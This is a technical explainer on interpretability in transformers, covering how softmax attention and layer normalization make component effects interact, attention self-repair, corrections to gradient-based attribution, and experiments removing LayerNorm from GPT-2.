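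Another way to avoid the alternating signs is to start from the fully masked input and add variables back. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) applies inclusion-exclusion to masked inputs to define AND terms and OR terms. The AND terms start from the fully masked input, so an AND gate of any size scores $+1$. The OR terms start from the intact input and remove variables, with a minus sign in front. The OR formula is the same as xINT's, with input variables in place of components.

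The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of components. A set of $n$ components has $2^n - 1$ nonempty subsets, of which $n$ are single components and the other $2^n - 1 - n$ are interactions. Two components have 1 interaction term, three have 4 and ten have 1,013. In GPT-2 small, it is feasible to measure all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads, but not all of the roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ terms.

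Grouping avoids most of this work when the question is about one component and a known set. Gong and colleagues show that removing a set $\mathcal{S}$ changes component $u$'s effect by the sum of all interaction terms, of every order, that link $u$ to members of $\mathcal{S}$. Measuring this change takes four runs: one intact, one without $u$, one without $\mathcal{S}$ and one without either. The result is only a total, so finding out which members of $\mathcal{S}$ are responsible takes further ablations.

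## How does softmax attention make effects depend on each other?

An attention head computes its output at position $i$ in four steps. Let $x_j$ be the normalized residual stream at position $j$, where $j$ is $i$ or any earlier position.

1. Three matrices turn stream vectors into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, keys $k_j = W_K x_j$ and values $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. Each position gets a score, $a_j = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector.
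3. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1: $s_j = e^{a_j} / \sum_k e^{a_k}$.
4. The head adds up the weighted values, $\sum_j s_j v_j$, and a last matrix maps the result back into the residual stream.

The matrices are linear, so they can't create interaction. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use to encode word order, can't either, because they are linear in the queries and keys, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out. Apart from normalization, which the next section covers, all of a head's interaction comes from the query-key product in step 2, the softmax in step 3 and the weight-value product in step 4.

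### Query times key

Suppose one component changes the query by $\Delta q$ and another changes the key by $\Delta k$. Multiplying out the new score gives

$$(q + \Delta q)\cdot(k + \Delta k) = q\cdot k + \Delta q\cdot k + q\cdot\Delta k + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k.$$

Only the last term remains in the second difference, as in the textbook model with a product term, so the interaction in the score is exactly $\Delta q\cdot\Delta k/\sqrt d$. If the corrupted query and key are both zero, the score is a perfect AND. If $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k$ point in opposite directions, INT is negative.

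The residual stream at each position is a sum of many components' outputs, so the attention score is a sum of products, one for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this out for features (learned directions in the activations). Each pair contributes the product of the two features' activations and a fixed number from the head's weights. With a hundred active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs.

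For a single mediator, most of these pairs are irrelevant. Write $m_q$ and $m_k$ for the mediator's changes to the query and the key, and $b_q$ and $b_k$ for the bypass's changes. In the second difference, only the mixed products survive:

$$\text{INT} = (m_q\cdot b_k + b_q\cdot m_k)/\sqrt{d}.$$

The product $m_q\cdot m_k$ is part of the PIE, so a component that writes at both positions can raise the score on its own. A component that writes only on the query side can raise the score only if the key contains something that aligns with what it writes.

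The cross term also causes errors in gradient-based estimates. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the query and the key both depend on one number, $X = 3$. The query is $4 \times 3 = 12$, the key is $5 \times 3 = 15$ and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but multiplying the gradient by the change in $X$ predicts a drop of 360. This prediction adds the effect of removing the query with the key still at 15 to the effect of removing the key with the query still at 12. Each effect is the full 180, because removing either one makes the product zero. Adding the noising effects of the two parts of an AND gate causes the same double counting.

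### Weight times value

The same algebra applies in step 4. Changing a weight by $\Delta s$ and the corresponding value by $\Delta v$ adds a cross term $\Delta s\,\Delta v$ to the output. Suppose a position's weight goes from 0.01 in the corrupted run to 0.9 in the clean run, its value goes from 0 to 1, and every other value is 0.

| | Value corrupted (0) | Value clean (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight corrupted (0.01)** | 0 | 0.01 |
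| **Weight clean (0.9)** | 0 | 0.9 |

INT is 0.89, nearly the whole effect. Denoising only the component that writes the value recovers about 1% of the output, because the head barely attends to that value. Denoising only the component that directs the attention recovers nothing, because the head attends to an empty value. Noising either component destroys almost all of the output.

A head's query, key and value often depend on different components. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that matter for a head's values are not always the ones that determine its scores. If the query, key and value each depend on a separate component, the head's output can require all three at once, and denoising any two of them may have little effect.

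The zeros in the table matter too. Because the weights sum to 1, a position can gain weight only if others lose it. If all positions held the same value, the head would output that value whatever the weights were, so moving attention affects the output only to the extent that the values differ.

### Keys compete for a fixed total

Now hold the values fixed and look at the softmax alone. Let one key have score $x$ while nine others have score 0. Its weight is $e^x/(e^x + 9)$:

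| Score $x$ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.451 | 0.858 | 0.978 |

Suppose two components each add 2 to the key's score. If the score starts at $-2$, either component alone raises the attention weight from 0.015 to 0.100, and both together raise it to 0.451, so INT is $0.451 - 0.100 - 0.100 + 0.015 \approx +0.27$. If the score starts at 2, either component alone raises the weight from 0.451 to 0.858, and both together raise it to 0.978, so INT is $0.978 - 0.858 - 0.858 + 0.451 \approx -0.29$. The same two additions are AND-like when the key starts with almost no attention and OR-like when it starts with nearly half.

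The weight $s$ is an S-shaped function of $x$, with second derivative $s(1-s)(1-2s)$. This derivative is positive when the key has less than half of the attention and negative when it has more. From a starting weight of about 0.2, the two writes fall evenly on either side of the halfway point, so INT is zero.

The halfway point depends on the other keys. With nine other keys at score 0, a key needs a score of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to get half of the attention. With 99, it needs 4.6. If the key starts from a score of 2 in that longer prompt, the weights are 0.069, 0.355 and 0.803, and INT is about $+0.16$, compared with $-0.29$ in the shorter one. So adding irrelevant text to a prompt can turn an OR-like pair into an AND-like one without changing what the two components write.

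Components also interact when they write to different keys. *Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026) proves that when only the score of key $i$ changes, by $\delta$, every other weight is divided by the same factor, $1 + s_i(e^\delta - 1)$. Raising $x$ from 2 to 4 gives a factor of 3.88, so each of the nine other weights falls from 0.061 to 0.016. A component that writes a value at one of those nine positions loses about three quarters of its effect through this head, although nothing at its own position has changed.

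Some models direct much of their attention to a token with little relevant content, often the first one. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a method that adds one adjustable number to the first token's score. Because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, changing this number also changes the weights on all the other tokens.

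### Two keys with the same content

When two positions hold the same information, competition leads to what Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. In their example, a head has weights $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Ablating a score here means lowering it until its position gets no weight.

| Ablated scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
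| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Neither ablation alone changes the output, but together they remove all of it. This is an OR gate, with an xINT of $+1$. The softmax itself moves the lost weight to the other copy, so no backup component is needed.

The effect also occurs with less extreme weights. Suppose two of the ten keys have score 4 and value 1, and the other eight have score 0 and value 0. The output is 0.932. Lowering one of the two high scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.073, while lowering both reduces it by 0.732, about five times the sum of the separate reductions.

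Gradients miss these scores as well. Let $z$ be the output of interest and let $g_k = \partial z/\partial s_k$ be its sensitivity to the weight on position $k$. Raising the score $a_j$ raises that position's own weight at the rate $s_j(1-s_j)$ and lowers each other weight at the rate $s_k s_j$. The chain rule adds up these changes:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = g_j s_j(1-s_j) - \sum_{k\ne j} g_k s_k s_j.$$

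The weights sum to 1, so $1 - s_j$ equals $\sum_{k\neq j} s_k$. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Each term in the sum compares position $j$ with a position $k$ that loses weight to it. If the two contribute equally, $g_j - g_k$ is zero and moving weight between them has no effect. In the three-position example, the sensitivities are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first score is $0.5 \times [0.5 \times (1-1) + 0 \times (1-0)] = 0$, even though the output's sensitivity to the first weight is 1.

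*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives an equivalent form of a score's gradient, which is the position's attention weight times the difference between its sensitivity and the weighted average sensitivity over all positions. The gradient is therefore near zero whenever the position contributes about as much as the average, even if that contribution is large.

Exact equality is rare, so Edin and colleagues also prove a bound. Call a position significant if its weight exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$, and suppose that all significant positions have the same $g$. The terms for significant positions then cancel, leaving only terms whose weights are at most $\epsilon$:

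$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right| \le \epsilon\, s_j \sum_{k\ \text{negligible}} |g_j - g_k|.$$

The assumption requires only that the value vectors affect the output equally, not that they be identical. But the bound can be loose in long prompts. For example, fifty positions with weight 0.009 each are all negligible at $\epsilon = 0.01$, yet together they hold 45% of the attention. The gradient is small when the positions with a different contribution have little total weight.

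### Does this happen in trained models?

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ranked all the attention weights on an input by $g_j s_j$, an estimate of how much each contributes to the output, and considered only heads and positions with at least one weight in the top 1%. Of these, they kept cases where at least two positions had a weight above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the sensitivities $g$ of those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean.

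Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers then ablated the two largest scores in each case, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as expected from the OR pattern. They report similar results for three scores. Loosening the cutoff from a tenth to a fifth added cases that showed less self-repair.

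These counts show that the effect is widespread, but not that it dominates. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads, and prompts in one of the fact-checking datasets average 336 tokens, so an average prompt has about 172,000 sets of attention weights. Even 1,200 cases would be under 1% of those sets, although the search covered only the most influential ones. The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers say they chose them to get a countable set of examples for plotting.

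Self-repair can hide important components when two different components write the matching information at the two key positions. Patching either one lowers only one score, so both look unimportant. If a single upstream component writes the information at both positions, patching it lowers both scores and the full effect appears. Edin and colleagues similarly argue that the joint effect is the right quantity to estimate if the intervention would change several interacting scores, and that the individual effect is right otherwise. It is hard to determine which case applies to a component in an early layer, because the number of paths to later scores grows exponentially with depth. Their correction method, GIM, assumes that all the interacting scores change.

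### Flat gradients at saturated attention

The gradient is also close to 0 when position $j$ already has nearly all of the attention, because every other $s_k$ is then close to 0 and so is the sum, whatever the values are. A single ablation does have a large effect in this case, but the gradient doesn't reflect it.

This matters because researchers use gradients to avoid running the model once per component. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between a component's corrupted and clean activations by the gradient of the output measure in the clean run. This estimates the effect of every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

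The linear estimate can be far too small, as the ten-key example shows. Suppose the key's score is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Its weight falls from 0.978 to 0.100, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 6 is only $0.978 \times 0.022 \approx 0.021$, so the linear estimate of the drop is $6 \times 0.021 \approx 0.13$, about a seventh of the true value.

The AtP\* method avoids the error of approximating the softmax linearly by recomputing it. To patch a query, it computes the attention weights from the corrupted run's query and the clean run's keys. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, so it treats only the part of the model after the softmax as linear.

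Keys take more work because each one affects the attention at every later position. Recalculating everything separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key changes only one score in each set of weights, so the formula from *Stop the Flip-Flop* gives the new weights without a full recalculation. Kramár and colleagues have a procedure whose compute grows only with the square of the length, and the correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

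They tested it on Pythia-12B with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a matched one about Beijing and China. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low despite their large true effects. Patching these often changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if saturation caused the errors. Recomputing the softmax removed many of them. *EAP-GP* (2025) instead handles saturation by averaging gradients along a path that connects the two inputs and adjusts to avoid flat regions.

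AtP\* estimates the effect of patching one query or one key at a time. When two keys in a head are redundant, patching either one has little effect, so even an accurate estimate won't reveal them. Patching the query can reveal them because it changes both scores at once.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Another way to deal with the softmax is to freeze it. Researchers usually do this when they build attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other on one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the standard method, in which researchers replace the MLP layers with more interpretable substitutes, then hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and researchers can calculate it exactly.

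With the attention weights frozen, a head adds up values in fixed proportions. This removes the query-key and softmax interactions, as well as the weight-value interaction, because the weights can no longer change. A feature that only directs attention gets no credit for doing so. The same limit applies to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for the model FLUX.1, notes that they show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

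*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) adds some of the missing information. It splits each attention score into its feature pairs, using the same expansion as above, and calls the terms QK attributions. It also calculates how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, which identifies the heads whose scores to examine.

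In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about visits to an Aunt Sally and then a second sentence that breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The older graph showed a direct connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model found that word. The QK attributions showed that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt".

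The researchers tested this by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature on the "Sally" token, but only where it entered the attention scores of the selected heads. The values still carried the information that the name was "Sally", but the model stopped copying it and predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, which would make the heads OR-like with respect to each other.

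A question about bananas shows the query-key product more directly. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt says red. In both cases, similar features on the "banana" token feed the answer, but different heads carry them. In one group of heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key together raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In a second group, the signs are reversed. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side moved attention from the first group's connection to the second's and changed the answer to "No". The effect of the banana features thus depends on the color in the query, because the attention score contains a product of the two.

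Not every pair of features interacts this way. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", the score had two main contributions: a "Mary" feature in the query matched a feature in the key for the token after "Mary", and features for aunts' and uncles' names in the query and key matched each other. Pairing either query feature with the other's key feature contributed little. Each match requires both a query feature and a key feature to be active, but the two matches add in the score before the softmax transforms it nonlinearly.

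QK attributions don't explain this last step. They break down each score, but the weight also depends on the scores of every other position. Kamath and colleagues say that understanding why a head attended to one token may require knowing why it didn't attend to others. Their method also calculates the terms for those other positions, but researchers have to search them by hand for the ones that mattered.

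*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides scores among a few groups of features but leaves part of each score unexplained. When the groups overlap, the shared part goes to whichever group the researchers remove first.

The number of terms depends partly on how the model was trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version further trained to attend to few positions. To account for 90% of a connection in the attribution graph, the sparse version needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads.

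### A plateau that softmax could explain but didn't

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions in which small changes to the residual stream barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes sharply. Softmax saturation may explain these regions, which become more distinct with training and in larger models.

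*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) examines which parts of GPT-2 Large produce activation plateaus. The researchers took two texts that differ only in their last token and recorded the residual stream at that token early in the model. They then gradually changed the activation from one text's value to the other's, ran the rest of the model at each step, and measured how close the output was to the original output for each text. For some pairs, the output hardly changed at first, switched abruptly, and then hardly changed again.

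Softmax can produce this shape because, as one score rises from far below the others to far above them, its weight stays near 0, climbs quickly and then stays near 1. In a discussion of the study, one of its researchers confirmed this using vectors chosen to make a head switch its attention from one token to another, and the head's output showed plateaus.

But in the real runs, attention contributed little. When the researchers fixed every attention layer's output at its average over all the steps, the curves barely changed. Fixing the MLP outputs the same way eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same curves, though it was fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm and may have learned to reproduce LayerNorm's role elsewhere in the network.

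The experiment covers only part of what attention does, because the texts share every token except the last. Keys and values at earlier positions are the same at every step, so $\Delta k = 0$ there and the cross term $\Delta q\cdot\Delta k$ is zero. The query and key both change only in the last token's score with itself. The result is good evidence that softmax saturation did not cause the plateaus in these examples. It is much weaker evidence about prompt pairs that differ in several places, such as the three-name corruption in the IOI task, where queries, keys and values can all change together.

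## How does layer normalization tie every component's effect to all the others?

Attention heads, MLP layers and the matrix that produces the logits all take a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. GPT-2 small has 25 normalization steps, two in each of its 12 layers and one at the end. Each step normalizes each token position separately.

Let $x$ be the stream at one position, with $H$ entries. LayerNorm computes

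$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h x_h, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_h (x_h - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm skips the mean and usually has no $\beta$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_h x_h^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

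*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can merge the mean subtraction, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into neighbouring layers, because these steps are linear. Only the division by $\sigma$ is nonlinear. If we ignore $\epsilon$, $\sigma$ is the length of the centred vector divided by $\sqrt H$, so this step divides that vector by its length, up to a constant factor.

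### A shared divisor

Suppose the stream is the sum of the outputs $c_1, \dots, c_n$ of several components (counting the initial token vector as one of them). Its normalized version is

$$\hat x = \frac{x}{\|x\|} = \frac{c_1}{\|c_1 + \dots + c_n\|} + \dots + \frac{c_n}{\|c_1 + \dots + c_n\|}.$$

Layer normalization divides each component's output by the same number, which depends on all the components. If one component increases the length of the residual stream vector at a position, the contributions of all the others at that position shrink, even if it writes in a direction unrelated to theirs.

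To get the derivative, add a small change $v$ to the stream. Its length changes by $\hat x \cdot v$, the part of $v$ that points along the stream. The quotient rule then gives the change in the normalized vector:

$$\frac{v}{\|x\|} - \frac{x\,(\hat x\cdot v)}{\|x\|^2} = \frac{v - (\hat x \cdot v)\,\hat x}{\|x\|}.$$

Normalization removes the part of a change $v$ that lies along the current stream vector and divides the rest by that vector's length. If $v$ points exactly along the stream vector, the derivative is zero, because making a vector longer doesn't change its direction.

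Layer normalization divides the residual stream by its length, so the same component output can have a much weaker effect at one position than at another. Baroni and colleagues found that in one early layer of GPT-2 Medium, the length of the stream at the first token grows from about 500 to about 3,600. After that layer, an output perpendicular to the stream changes the normalized vector only about a seventh as much as it would have before.

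### Two small examples

Take a stream with two coordinates, divide it by its length and read off the first coordinate. The corrupted stream is $(0, 3)$, so there is a background of 3 in the second coordinate and nothing to read in the first. Two components each write 2 to the first coordinate when clean:

| Clean components | Stream | Length | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 3) | 3.000 | 0.000 |
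| Either one | (2, 3) | 3.606 | 0.555 |
| Both | (4, 3) | 5.000 | 0.800 |

INT is $0.800 - 0.555 - 0.555 + 0 = -0.31$, which is OR-like. The readout cannot exceed 1, so it saturates as the first coordinate dominates the stream. INT also depends on the starting point. If the first coordinate starts at $-4$, the same two writes take the readout from $-0.800$ to $-0.555$ and then to 0, and INT is $+0.31$.

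Now let one component write 2 to the first coordinate while the other cuts the background from 3 to 1:

| Clean components | Stream | Length | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 3) | 3.000 | 0.000 |
| Only the writer | (2, 3) | 3.606 | 0.555 |
| Only the cutter | (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2.236 | 0.894 |

INT is $0.894 - 0.555 - 0 + 0 = +0.34$, which is AND-like. The cutter writes nothing to the coordinate that we read, so its PIE is zero and its entire effect is interaction. If it instead raised the background from 1 to 3, INT would be $-0.34$. An OR gate also gives a negative INT, but here the two components would not be redundant, because the one that raised the background would only be diluting the other's effect.

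Differentiating a second time shows what produces these signs. Let the output be $w \cdot \hat x$, where $w$ is the direction being read. If the mediator adds a small vector $u$ and the bypass adds a small vector $v$, then

$$\text{INT} \approx -\frac{(w\cdot u)(\hat x\cdot v) + (w\cdot v)(\hat x\cdot u) + (w\cdot\hat x)(u\cdot v) - 3(w\cdot\hat x)(\hat x\cdot u)(\hat x\cdot v)}{\|x\|^2}.$$

When the stream has almost nothing in the direction being read, $w\cdot\hat x$ is close to zero and only the first two products remain. Each multiplies what one part writes to the readout by how much the other changes the stream's length. For the writer and the cutter, the formula gives $-(2 \times -2)/9 = 0.44$ at the corrupted stream. The exact value, 0.34, is the average of this curvature over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs.

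The formula also divides by the squared length of the stream, while the first derivative divides only by the length. Doubling the stream's length therefore halves the separate effects of small, fixed-size writes but cuts their interaction to a quarter.

### Removing a head amplifies what remains

Researchers usually split the logits into direct contributions from each component by keeping the divisor from the clean run, a method called direct logit attribution. In the example with two writers, this gives each of them $2/5 = 0.40$, and the two contributions add up to the full readout of 0.80. But removing one writer lowers the readout by only 0.245, to 0.555, because the stream is now shorter and dividing by its smaller length raises the other writer's contribution by 0.155.

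Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the general version. Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ its divisor and $L$ the direction that determines the correct token's logit, so that $\text{logit} = L\cdot r/S$. Ablating a head in the last layer changes its output by $\Delta H$ and the divisor to $S'$. Write $\Delta\text{DE} = L\cdot\Delta H/S$ for the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. The new logit is

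$$\frac{L\cdot(r + \Delta H)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}),$$

and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is above 1, so the first term amplifies the other components' contribution to the logit. Since a correct token's logit is usually much larger than one head's direct effect, a small change in the divisor can matter. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes all of that effect. With a ratio of 1.02, the new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. With a ratio of about 1.053, the logit stays at 10, and with a higher ratio it rises.

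This form of self-repair doesn't restore any information the head supplied. The final divisor scales all the logits by the same factor (apart from a constant offset from $\beta$), so it can't change their order. The same formula holds for the logit difference. A shorter stream therefore increases the lead of whichever token is ahead after the ablation, even if that token is wrong.

### How much self-repair comes from rescaling?

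Rushing and Nanda isolated the rescaling by using the last layer of Pythia-160M. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so a last-layer head has no later head or MLP layer to compensate for its removal. If removing the head changes the logit by less than the head's direct effect, only the final LayerNorm can be responsible.

They ran the model on a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data. Because a head usually matters on only a few tokens, they kept the 2% on which the head had the largest direct effect. They then ablated the head in three ways and compared the divisors. For one head, the stream became shorter on 91% of these tokens when they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zero. They chose this head because it showed the effect well, so these percentages aren't typical of the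 model.

They attribute the shortening to components' tendency to agree. If a head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, so their outputs point partly the same way. How much a component adds to the stream's length depends heavily on this agreement. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 1 and a head writes a vector of length 0.1. Removing that vector shortens the stream from 1.1 to 1 if it points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, but only from about 1.005 to 1 if it is perpendicular. An output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to align with the stream, so substituting it for the head's output doesn't restore the lost length.

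Zero ablation can have a particularly large effect on the divisor. Zeroing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream by around 5%, which is enough to cancel the whole drop in the logit in the example with a logit of 10. For some tokens, zeroing a last-layer head even raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been contributing positively to it. For one last-layer head of GPT-2 small, however, all three kinds of ablation changed the divisor by similar amounts.

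Rushing and Nanda then extended the measurement to earlier layers of several models, where later heads and MLP layers can also respond to an ablation. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all these later components and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final LayerNorm. On average across many layers, this remainder made up for about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

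That 30% is an average, and the share varies widely across tokens. On many tokens, the repair from LayerNorm was larger than the head's total direct effect. Because averaging the raw ratios gave extreme values, the researchers limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%. This limit also counts tokens where rescaling made the loss worse as 0%, which raises the average. The researchers describe the 30% as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

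The paper's introduction and discussion describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the measurement is a share of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model makes up for 0.6 of it, with 0.3 coming from rescaling, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

Rescaling is a side effect of LayerNorm's usual arithmetic when an ablation changes the length of the residual stream. The finding changed how Rushing and Nanda interpret self-repair, which they had first assumed was a mechanism dedicated to compensating for lost components. They recommend that researchers avoid zero ablation or freeze LayerNorm while ablating.

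### Does rescaling create the appearance of backup heads?

Other self-repair comes from heads that change their output (covered in a later section). In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, three heads write much of the signal for the correct name, and eight documented backup heads contribute more when researchers ablate those three. To look for such backups, Gong and colleagues rank the other heads by how much the size of each head's ablation effect grows once the three main heads are ablated.

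Normalization could distort this ranking. If removing the main heads reduces the norm of the residual stream, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution becomes larger, so a head could seem more important even though its output hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues tested this by recording the divisor at every LayerNorm in the intact run and using the same values in the ablated runs.

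They measured the ranking's quality by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| | LayerNorm free to change | Divisors frozen |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for finding the backups | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Mean growth of the eight backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Mean growth of the other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

The backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling did not create the signal. The other heads' growth fell by more, which made the backups easier to pick out. Freezing the mean as well gave an AUC of 0.978.

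These runs used zero ablation, which Rushing and Nanda found can change the divisor the most. With LayerNorm free to change, Gong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.941 from zeroing outputs, 0.974 from replacing them with averages, and 0.961 from replacing them with outputs sampled from other prompts and positions. Both replacements did better than zeroing, which fits the idea that changes in length add noise to the ranking, although the replacement values could differ in other ways that matter.

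The remaining 20% of the backups' growth can't be compared directly with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the 20% is a change in the growth of the backups' ablation effects over the whole output distribution, while the 30% is a capped share of a single head's direct effect on one logit.

### Models without LayerNorm

Freezing the divisors in a trained model puts its later layers in conditions they weren't trained for. Baroni and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 models to work with fixed divisors. They replaced each $\sigma$ with its average over many tokens, which makes the normalization linear. Replacing every $\sigma$ at once broke the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between. They started with the normalizations before the MLP layers, then replaced those before the attention layers, and finally the one before the logits. They also added a training penalty that kept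 the length of the final residual stream similar across positions.

According to the researchers' summary, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, this took between 0.3% and 1% of the original amount of training data. The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives each model's cross-entropy loss on a filtered version of the Pile. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, so lower is better.

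| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the originals. Even the largest gap lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only about 9%. Part of the gap comes from the fine-tuning itself, because models fine-tuned with LayerNorm also got slightly worse on this text. Compared with those models, removing LayerNorm added only 0.01 to 0.06 to the loss. Fine-tuning for longer did not close the gap.

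The filtering matters for the largest model, GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, the version without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median losses were similar. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused the high average. They contained characters, such as tabs, that didn't appear in the fine-tuning data, and the model assigned extremely low probabilities to the correct next tokens. Normalization may usually prevent such extremes because it gives the final vector a nearly fixed length, which limits how large any logit can be.

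The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models don't need it to maintain comparable performance. The evidence fits this narrower claim better, because fine-tuning may have moved some of LayerNorm's function to other parts of the network. Baroni and colleagues' conference slides list as an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

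### What changes when the divisor is constant

For each attention head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect, which they computed by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the normalization. In the original model, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the difference was exactly zero, as it had to be, because a fixed divisor makes the final step linear. The 49% figure is for zero ablation at the final LayerNorm, which removes the head's output entirely. Replacing the output with a more typical value could give a smaller error.

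None of the paper's four interpretability analyses measures self-repair, but the formula for last-layer heads implies that a constant divisor would eliminate repair through rescaling, because $S = S'$ and the logit changes by exactly $\Delta\text{DE}$. Later heads and MLP layers could still contribute to repair, including the last layer's MLP in GPT-2, which runs after that layer's attention heads.

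Some neurons depend on LayerNorm for nearly all of their effect, which comes from interaction, as with the cutter in the small example. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer, mostly write in directions that the output matrix ignores, so they hardly change any logit directly. But they change the length of the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm then scales all the logits up or down, which makes the model more or less confident.

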